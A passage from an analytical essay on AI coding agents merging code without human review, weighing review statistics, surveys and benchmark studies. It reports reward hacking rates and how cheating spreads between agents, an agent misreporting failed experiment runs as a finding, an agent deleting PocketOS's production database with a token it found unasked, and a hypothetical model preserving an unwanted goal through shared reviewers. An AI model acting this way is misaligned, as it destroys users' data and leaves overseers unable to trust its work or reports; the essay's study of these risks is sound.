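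The case for this view is that an engineer can ask Claude to explain any part of the program when needed. Claude reads the current code, whereas a colleague remembers it as it was when they last worked on it. Long before AI agents existed, teams were already maintaining programs too large for any one person to remember. The Claude Code team also has a principle, "You land it, you own it", so someone should always be responsible for a change even if nobody knows the whole program.

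But on older teams, several people each knew a few parts of the code well, and their knowledge overlapped. They gained much of that knowledge by reading each other's changes, as Osmani noted in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) four months before the Anthropic post. Asking Claude can replace that knowledge only when somebody already knows what to ask.

claudenews objects that Claude both writes the code and explains it, so a team needs some way to tell when a confident explanation is wrong. An anonymous commentary can't show how often this happens at Anthropic, but the problem is real. Suppose the online shop refunds a customer one cent more than they paid. Claude can probably trace the price and refund calculations in minutes, faster than any employee could, and find that they round at different stages. But if it misread the shop's terms when it wrote both calculations, it may explain that both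 are correct, and someone who knows the terms would have to point out the mistake.

The two sides therefore expect different things when something breaks. If Anthropic's team is right, engineers should find the cause about as quickly as before, however large the program gets, and a rollback should protect users in the meantime. The team's critics should also expect most repairs to be quick, but a few failures to last much longer, especially those that involve several parts of the program or begin with a wrong explanation from Claude. Dex Horthy's dark factory ended in such a failure. A revert rate would barely reflect this difference, so the time from the first alert to a correct diagnosis would be a better test, particularly for the slowest cases.

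Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives the critics some support. According to *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sessions that ran into trouble still reached a verified success 15% of the time when the user was an expert at the task, and 4% when the user was a novice. Novices also gave up more often. So human understanding seems to matter most once the agent has gone wrong. However, the study rated people as experts partly because they noticed and corrected Claude's mistakes, so some of the result follows from the definition. The study also ended in April, before the release of the models the team used over the summer, and it measured skill at a task rather than knowledge of a whole program.

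### Why an AI laboratory has more at stake

A fault in one of Anthropic's products can harm its users and also affect how Anthropic builds its next model. The company's engineers use Claude Code for their own work, and the main repository serves research jobs as well as products. Anthropic says Claude can now "autonomously iterate on research loops", meaning it can run an experiment, study the result, change the code and try again.

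A faulty change of perhaps three lines to the program that grades a model's answers during training could give full marks to code that only appears to have passed its tests. Nothing would crash, and the scores might even improve. Engineers might not discover the mistake until the model had finished training and started cutting corners in real work. They could revert the change in a minute, but that wouldn't alter what the model had learned, and retraining it could be very expensive. Meanwhile, the same model might be writing and reviewing thousands of changes a day, so the damage would spread widely.

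Shared blind spots are worse in this setting because one generation of models can pass them to the next. If Claude doesn't notice a certain kind of mistake in training code, it may approve changes that leave its successor unable to notice it either. The same could happen with an unwanted goal, if a model favoured changes that preserved it and the copies reviewing its work shared it. This risk is hypothetical, but neither reverts nor incidents would give much warning of it, so independent review of this kind of code matters far more than Claude Code's revert rate would suggest.

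## How often review is skipped, and whether failures have risen

Vercel, Intercom and Anthropic set rules for which changes may merge unread, and have published some of the results. Most teams that use agents publish nothing, so researchers have to infer their practices from pull request records on GitHub, and the estimates differ widely. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), a tracker of coding agents' public work, found that between early May and early June 2026, 44.3% of agents' merged pull requests in "significant" repositories had no human reviewer. From mid-July to mid-August, the share was 54.5%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the unreviewed share had fallen from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people.

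### Why the estimates disagree

The two sets of figures cover different months, so both could be right if teams relaxed their reviewing in the spring of 2026. There is some evidence against this. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined popular repositories from December 2024 to September 2026 and found that 30% of agents' pull requests received a review thread (a discussion attached to a line of code), the same share as for people's. This measure includes pull requests that never merged and misses approvals without comments, so it isn't comparable with the other estimates. Still, it gives no sign that maintainers of popular projects ignored agents' work more than people's over the period as a whole.

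Sampling probably explains more of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues used 2,860 repositories that had at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and pull requests from both agents and people. Their 12% figure pools all pull requests, so the busiest projects count most. When they gave each project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's had merged without human review.

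Amplifying's sample leans towards small projects. For most agents, Amplifying took one pull request from each of 120 repositories, so a hobby project counted as much as a large one. It also treated any repository owned by an organisation as significant, even one with no stars, which lets in one-person companies with nobody else to review the code.

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median project's rate of skipping review was close to zero in every month, for both agents' and people's pull requests. The early average was high because 34% of the repositories with agents' pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review. That share had fallen to 13% by February 2026.

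The ten-point rise Amplifying found over the summer is weak evidence of a trend. Its samples contained 230 and 268 pull requests, so even if they were random, the true rise could be anywhere from about one point to 19. The mix of agents also changed. Only the second sample included ZCode, an agent whose pull requests had a human reviewer just 13.3% of the time. Across the five agents with comparable figures in both samples, the average share of pull requests without a reviewer rose from 44% to 48%, but it fell for two of them, Copilot and Claude Code.

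### Who counts as a reviewer

All of these figures depend on how researchers classify the person who asked the agent for the change. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by which humans took part in the review, again giving each project equal weight:

| Humans who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
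| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

About 65% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of people's, if the agent counts as the author and the person who invoked it counts as independent. If the agent is considered only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to about 25%.

Anthropic's Claude Code team takes the second view, which is safer because someone who misunderstood the problem when writing the prompt may well misunderstand it again when reading the code. By that standard, about three-quarters of agents' merges went unreviewed, far more than in any of the headline figures. Just over half of people's merges also went unreviewed, so merging without a second person was already common in these projects.

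The GitHub account an agent uses also affects whether its work appears to have been reviewed. Copilot opens pull requests from its own bot account, so the developer who assigned the task appears as a separate reviewer. Codex normally opens them under the developer's account, so a developer who checks its work appears to be checking their own. Farrag found that the people who had assigned work to Copilot wrote about 62% of the review comments on its pull requests. The difference in accounts may be one reason why Amplifying's summer sample shows a human reviewer on 79.5% of Copilot's pull requests and only 32% of Codex's. It can't be the only reason, because Devin, Cognition's agent, also uses a bot account and its figure was also 32%.

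Some comments that look human come from AI, because people can post an AI's review from their personal accounts and some review apps have ordinary-looking names. Farrag found that 2.3% of the comments studied on agents' pull requests (2,129) seemed to come from people but had the severity labels or collapsible sections typical of AI review tools. The real share must be higher if people also paste in AI reviews without such formatting. GitHub data also misses some human review, such as when a colleague reads the code on the author's screen.

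### Which changes go unread

In projects that sometimes merged changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The rates for people's pull requests varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think the projects chose which of the agents' changes to review by how risky they seemed.

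An unread test can do more harm than an unread bug fix, even though customers never run tests, because teams rely on tests to check all their other code. A single test that expects the wrong result can let through many faults. A team that stops reading its tests therefore weakens the fast feedback that made it reasonable to stop reading other code.

Even when people review agents' code, they may not look closely. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agents' pull requests also merged faster, although the median time rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented on it less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a reviewer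 but each reviewer pays less attention.

### Why merge rates do not measure autonomy

Many studies of agents use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests whose latest version ends in October 2025. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 33,596 of these pull requests, all from repositories with at least 100 stars. They found that 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without merging, and the rest were still open.

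The 71.5% merge rate doesn't measure how much of the work agents can do on their own. A merge shows that a person or a rule accepted the change, but not who read or corrected the code. AIDev also doesn't separate work that agents started themselves from work that people requested. Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to merge, so a high merge rate can be a sign of close human involvement.

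Merge rates also depend on what happens before a pull request exists. If a developer discards four bad attempts and submits a fifth that is merged, the merge rate is 100%, even though the agent failed 80% of the time. Some of the gap between Codex (82.6% merged) and Copilot (43.0%) may therefore come from differences in how people use them.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the discussion and history of 364 merged pull requests from AIDev. In 7.7% the agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7% the reviewer added corrections. They saw neither in 79.1% and couldn't tell in the rest. A reviewer who reads good code carefully may have nothing to correct, so the 79.1% doesn't measure autonomy. They also excluded pull requests without any human comments, which are the most likely to have been merged unread.

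Counting every rejection as an agent's failure is just as misleading. Of 353 rejected pull requests, only 35.7% showed a clear technical failure. Others were duplicates, had been abandoned or closed with no explanation. (Maintainers also turn down code that works, for reasons that tests don't measure.)

### What companies say they do

Public repositories reveal little about private companies, where most commercial software is written. LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*).

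In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the earlier figure doesn't mean that half of companies have dropped human review. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29% of respondents gave both answers, which means many companies must be using agents' reviews in addition to human ones.

The quality of human reviews is more worrying. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the program's structure and how much else it could break.

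CodeRabbit benefits from some of these answers. For example, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It has less to gain from the 82% figure, which suggests that most customers aren't ready to replace human reviewers. CodeRabbit has gone further than most respondents. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the right to skip it until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to be honest about risk, which a classifier that reads only the code can't provide.

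### Whether releases have become less stable

The largest survey on this question comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how teams deliver software. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered its questions in June and July 2025 for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It then compared people in similar circumstances who had adopted AI to different degrees.

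In 2025, people who had adopted more AI reported higher throughput, which covers how quickly and how often changes reach production and how fast teams recover from a failed release. They also reported more instability, which DORA measures by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with 7.2% higher instability but 1.5% lower throughput. Harvey (2025), the programme's lead, says in the summary *DORA 2025* that the loss of stability is common where a company's foundations aren't solid.

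This finding is more credible than most vendors' findings because Google sells AI coding tools and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. But it is weak evidence about merging code without review. Respondents gave their own estimates, and 61% had never used AI in "agent mode", where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. DORA was mostly measuring the effects of chatbots and code completion.

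Respondents with higher adoption also reported better code quality, so bad code alone is less likely to explain the instability. Teams may have been producing more changes than their testing and release processes could handle. DORA favours this kind of explanation but acknowledges that its survey can't show why stability didn't improve along with speed.

DORA also tested a version of Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort. If AI lets teams repair faults quickly, instability should do less damage where people use more AI. DORA found no evidence of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is evidence against the argument as a general rule, but weaker evidence against Lopopolo's own case, because he limited the argument to teams with very high output, and few of DORA's respondents had agents that could find and fix a fault overnight.

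In a more recent survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*, LeadDev). Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software in July and August 2026.

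Undo's 81% figure doesn't show that AI made outages more common. Suppose a company has five incidents in six months, each caused by one change, and AI writes 30% of its changes. If AI's changes are as safe as people's, the chance that at least one incident involves AI is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so Undo's figure is about what one might expect if AI had made no difference. Intercom's claim that people had approved every change behind its past outages has the same flaw, because it doesn't account for the share of all changes that people had approved.

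Undo's other findings are more useful, although they also suit a company that sells debugging tools. Respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. About 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. DORA found faster delivery, but it surveyed a much broader group. Companies with complicated, critical software may well gain less from AI.

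### Faults found after agents' changes merged

Studies of individual changes avoid some of these problems. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, matched by project and period, in popular Python repositories. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

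This is better evidence than either survey that agents' merged code was not generally more faulty in 2025. But people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which should have produced fewer bugs whoever did them. Like Intercom, the study groups changes by author, so human review may partly explain the result. Data collection ended in November 2025, which left little time for bugs in the latest changes to be found.

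Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main measure because projects also revert changes when they redesign or tidy up code. This adds to the doubts about Vercel's and Intercom's low revert rates.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the code from 30 merged pull requests in which an agent had tried to make a program faster and had also changed a test. They timed each program before and after the change. Eighteen pull requests delivered the improvement by the study's standard, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. In 14 of the 30, the change also altered the program's behavior on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

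Some of those differences may be harmless, and 30 performance fixes can't represent agents' work in general. But they show how a fault can stay out of every statistic on reverts and incidents. Nobody will revert a change that fails to make the online shop's search page faster. If the change also drops products with accented names from the results, customers may assume that the shop doesn't sell them.

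Among the 1,262 performance fixes from which the 30 came, the content of a fix had little to do with whether it merged. The project's history mattered much more, and acceptance rose from 33% to 84% with the share of agents' earlier pull requests that the project had merged. Some maintainers may have trusted an agent because its earlier work was good, and others may have been approving out of habit.

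### Why more failures need not mean less review

Even if every survey showed that failures had risen, it would be hard to tell whether skipped reviews were the cause. The number of faulty changes that merge is roughly

N × p × (1 − r × c)

where N is the number of changes, p is the chance that a change is faulty after automatic checks, r is the share of changes that someone reviews, and c is the share of faults that a reviewer catches. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 2% are faulty, and reviewers read everything and catch half of the faults. Ten faulty changes merge. If agents triple the number of changes and nothing else happens, the total rises to 30. A second company that raises its output by only half and stops reviewing altogether also ends up with 30. Both have adopted more AI and suffered three times as many failures, but only one has dropped review.

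Dividing by the number of changes distinguishes these two companies, since 1% of the first company's changes are faulty and 2% of the second's. It doesn't help with a third company that also makes 1,500 changes and reviews them all, but whose rushed reviewers catch only a tenth of the faults. That company merges 27 faulty changes, a rate of 1.8%, and its records show a person approved each one. Larger pull requests can also raise the failure rate, because each has more places for a fault. In LeadDev's survey, 67% of respondents said their pull requests had grown.

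As at Vercel and Meta, the choice of which changes to review also distorts any comparison. Timing does too. If companies bring back strict review after an outage, those with the worst records may review the most. A larger survey would have the same problems. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain their own GitHub trends, so they turned to practitioners' accounts and used them to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between those factors. They conclude that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

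GitHub's records show who took part in a review but seldom what happened in production, while the surveys cover incidents but don't link them to particular changes. A company has records of both its reviews and its incidents. It could choose at random which low-risk changes get a human review, then trace later faults to the changes in each group. Vercel did not choose at random. Few companies seem ready to run such a test. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs don't measure code review.

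## Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

A team that merges agents' code unread usually relies on its tests to stop bad changes. Asking the people responsible for the code whether they would merge changes that passed is one way to judge how safe this is without waiting for faults in production. In a March 2026 study of this kind, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed their tests.

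### What four maintainers rejected

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the original fix, and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests the agent hasn't seen.

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models, covering 95 of the tasks. The benchmark's tests had passed on 265 of the pull requests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally do, and were not told whether a person or a model had written a given change.

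Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so they also reviewed 47 merged changes that people had written for the same tasks. They accepted only 68%. METR counts 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers would accept 25 of those changes. The raw gap is 35 points. The adjustment raises the model's maintainer score to 25 / 0.68, or about 37, which shrinks the gap to 23. The study's actual average gaps are similar: 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. The standard error on the adjusted gap is 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

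The human baseline is the least certain part of the comparison. It rests on only 47 changes, so the true human acceptance rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Adjusted for this baseline, the score of the model with a 34% acceptance rate could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human changes, which were already in their projects, and that would make the agents look worse by comparison. But reviewers were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

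The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person did all the pytest reviews, so it's impossible to say whether that project has higher standards or just a stricter reviewer. But all three projects had a gap, so one strict reviewer can't account for it.

### Style, breakage and fixes that didn't work

Maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others because they broke other code, and others because they didn't solve the problem. The balance of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many test failures were replaced by changes whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably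 weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

Simon Ritter of the software company Azul says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The evidence partly supports him, since these maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once merged, but the adjustment is meant to account for this. METR also tried an easier standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it, yet the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Some fixes also failed to work, which taste doesn't explain.

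A more serious limitation is that the agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the first review. The maintainers also had to review without CI, because the old versions of the projects could no longer run it. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

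The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects even two- to tenfold gaps to close quickly, because AI capabilities double every three to six months. The study found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so its figures may not reflect how often maintainers would reject agents' work today.

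The closest follow-up is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down what would make them refuse a change. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A change that fails any essential requirement gets zero and the rest are marked for quality, so these scores aren't acceptance rates. They show that a newer model still failed to meet many of the maintainers' written standards. Because Cognition chose difficult tasks and published no human baseline, they can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025.

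### How a change can pass and still be wrong

A test checks one example of a program's behaviour. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add free delivery for orders over $50. One test checks that a $60 order ships free, and another checks that a $40 order is charged the usual $5 for delivery. The agent's code applies the $50 threshold to the pre-discount price. Both tests pass, since neither order has a discount. Then a customer with a 20% voucher buys $55 of goods, pays $44 and gets free delivery, which the shop never intended.

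Another test would catch this, but somebody has to think of it. If orders can differ in ten yes-or-no ways, such as whether they have a voucher, a gift card or a foreign address, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Programmers test the few they expect to cause trouble.

Code that passes its tests can also be badly designed, and tests of current behaviour can't detect a design that will lead to mistakes when someone changes the code later. For example, one FrontierCode task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved. Under the task's criteria, this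 was grounds for rejection. A less strict maintainer might have merged the change and fixed it afterwards, which would take minutes for one function and much longer for a few hundred.

### When the tests are too strict

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark in the maintainer study. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and no longer recommends it.

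Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In the shop, a task might ask for an error message when a payment fails, but the test would reject "Your card was declined" because it checks for "Card declined". Other tasks left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. According to OpenAI, part of the problem is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular solution, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution fairly.

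The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score only 70% on those, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of those passes. Others may come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or from models seeing the original solutions in training, a problem OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified.

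In the maintainer study, agents did better on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. Overly strict tests don't explain much of this gap, because they make test scores too low. METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task, although these changes weren't a random sample.

For a company that merges code automatically, an overly strict test is mostly a nuisance because it holds back a good change until someone resolves the failure. It does more harm if an agent makes good code worse to pass the test.

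### What happens when agents aim at the tests

Passing a test is weaker evidence that code is correct when an agent can keep trying until it passes. Suppose an agent takes on 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and gets the code right 90% of the time on the easy tasks and 5% of the time on the hard ones. Every correct change passes the tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones, by luck. With one attempt per task, about 53 changes pass, and about five of those are wrong.

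If the agent can retry until it passes, all 100 tasks eventually produce a passing change. On the hard tasks, 5% of attempts are correct and 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10) are wrong but pass anyway. So about two-thirds of the hard tasks end with faulty code, and 33 of the 100 passing changes are wrong. Retrying has raised the share of faulty changes among those that pass from one in ten to one in three, even though neither the agent nor the tests have got worse.

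This assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures. In practice, error messages help the agent but, as with StrongDM's scenarios, also reveal what the tests look for. Some agents then resort to reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because a person or another AI model usually has to decide whether an agent cheated, and either can be wrong.

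Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published rates averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

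The scenarios cover various kinds of work and presumably offer more chances to cheat than most pull requests do, so the 4.1% rate shouldn't be read as the share of Claude's code changes that are dishonest. The differences between models matter more here, because a test suite that is good evidence about one model's work may be nearly useless for another's. A company that changes models without changing its tests could weaken its main safeguard without noticing.

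Instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. An auto-merge rule is roughly equivalent to that instruction if the agents know about the rule and there are no other checks.

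Cheating also spread between agents. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% cheated again, compared with a 32% cheating rate among agents that had seen only an empty record on the first problem. A single merged cheat could therefore reappear in other agents' work, much as bad patterns did in the code Codex wrote for OpenAI's team.

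### Current models against an employee's standard

Benchmarks with automatic tests measure only the work that tests can check. The research group Epoch AI has instead given models tasks from its staff's jobs and had people grade the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. The tasks include coding, data analysis, graphic design, and research planning.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because somebody still has to find and fix whatever is wrong. In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

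A model that meets 65% of requirements on average can still produce very little work that is ready to use. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%, of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher. Still, this is why a model can be very useful to someone who checks its work but not yet good enough to use unchecked.

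These results probably understate how well agents write code, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. But Hong and colleagues describe a mistake that would worry a software team. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. The experiment ran to the end, so a test that only checked whether it finished would have passed.

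Agents have also made progress. Epoch AI dropped one simple charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

### How far stronger checks narrow the gap

Ritter also said in LeadDev that the rejections may mean the projects didn't have enough tests. If a maintainer can say what is wrong with a change, the team can often write a check that finds the same fault in later changes, so nobody has to look for it. Teams can also hide some tests from the agent, as StrongDM does with its scenarios, and have other agents review the code.

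SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the agents, but the maintainers still rejected about half of the code that passed. Hiding the tests therefore isn't enough by itself to ensure that passing code is acceptable.

FrontierCode offers some evidence for stronger checks. It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix can't be testing the fix. It also limits the length of a change and the files it may touch, and an AI model compares the style with the maintainer's written criteria. Its developers also tried to get bad solutions past these checks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version gives no marks to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online.

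Lu and colleagues say that all this cut misjudgements by 81%. They describe the figure in one place as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in errors of both kinds compared with other leading benchmarks. The figure also comes from Cognition's assessment of its own product. A large improvement is still believable, given how many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks turned out to be broken.

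The evidence on agent reviewers is more mixed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents found most of the broken tasks, and OpenAI says that checking at this scale used to be too expensive. But the engineers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Agents may therefore be worst at noticing what a test leaves out, which is what a reviewer needs to notice when the tests have passed. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, compared with 94% after seeing one accepted. Rejection reduced cheating but left it common. Hiding rejected attempts from other agents might help more.

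Good checks take a lot of work to write, which limits this approach. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The human-written fixes in the 2026 maintainer study averaged about 17 changed lines, which a maintainer can read in minutes. Limits on size and the rule that new tests must fail on the old code take little work, because a team can set them up once and apply them to every pull request. But they wouldn't catch the free delivery mistake, because the test with the $60 order fails on the old code and passes on the new, as required, and the change may be only four lines long. To catch it, somebody has to know that the free delivery limit applies to what customers actually pay, and write that down before the agent starts. This is worth the effort for a rule that thousands of later changes could break, and in a port the old program already shows what the correct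 behavior is. For a feature that one agent will build once, reading the code is often less work.

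## The PocketOS deletion and the limits of undoing a change

Tests and code review can stop a bad change only if the change goes through them. A coding agent with the right credentials can run commands that alter a live system without opening a pull request. On 24 April 2026 an agent did this at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In about nine seconds it deleted the company's production database and, as far as anyone at PocketOS could tell, the recent backups too.

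### What the agent did

Accounts of the incident disagree about some basic facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found and used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. But PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the command itself, which went to a different hosting company, Railway, and Railway has confirmed it. The credential was a Railway API token, a string of characters that works like a password and lets a program give Railway instructions. (Amazon's agent Kiro did delete an AWS environment, but that was a separate incident.)

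According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could do anything else.

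The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the ID of the volume that held the production data. Railway ran the command immediately, without asking anyone to confirm it. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees about the command and the token, and adds that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while requests from programs had no such delay. Railway knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent.

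Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says Crane's token had the broadest access Railway offers and that Railway also had narrower ones limited to a single workspace or project, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes don't restrict what a token can do within its workspace or project, so one for PocketOS's production project could apparently still have deleted the production database.

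### What Railway recovered

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, but customers who had signed up after it was made no longer had accounts, and the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

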